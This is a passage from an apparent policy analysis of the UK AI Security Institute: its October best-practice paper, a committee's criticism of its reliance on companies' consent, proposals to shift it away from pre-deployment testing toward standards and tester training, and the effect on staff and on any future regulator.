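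AISI had set out its own view on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It acknowledged that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks. It also acknowledged that some risks now appeared while a model was still in development, which weakens the case for relying mainly on tests just before release. AISI proposed to work with companies on better practices that could later become the basis for formal standards, but it did not want to impose requirements on the companies.

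A month later, the committee complained about AISI's reliance on companies' consent. This was mainly a criticism of the law, since AISI could be very good at testing and still be unable to do what a regulator does.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggested that AISI depend less on early access to models. It could help British companies become trusted AI testers, set the standards for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research on verifying what AI systems and agents are doing. Other governments' institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also thought AISI should not become a research funder, although it already has a grants programme.

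Under these proposals, AISI would run fewer pre-deployment tests, so staff would face fewer rushed deadlines. But training outside testers and writing standards would take up experienced people's time long before anyone else could take over their work. Some researchers might also find that work less rewarding than examining the newest models, which AISI advertises to applicants as one of the attractions of the job.

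On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond to AI and had not ruled out any kind of intervention. Narayan was replying to a letter the chair had sent before the Financial Times article, so the reply was not a response to the stress report. If ministers created a regulator, it would need people who understand frontier models, and AISI's testers would be among the obvious candidates.
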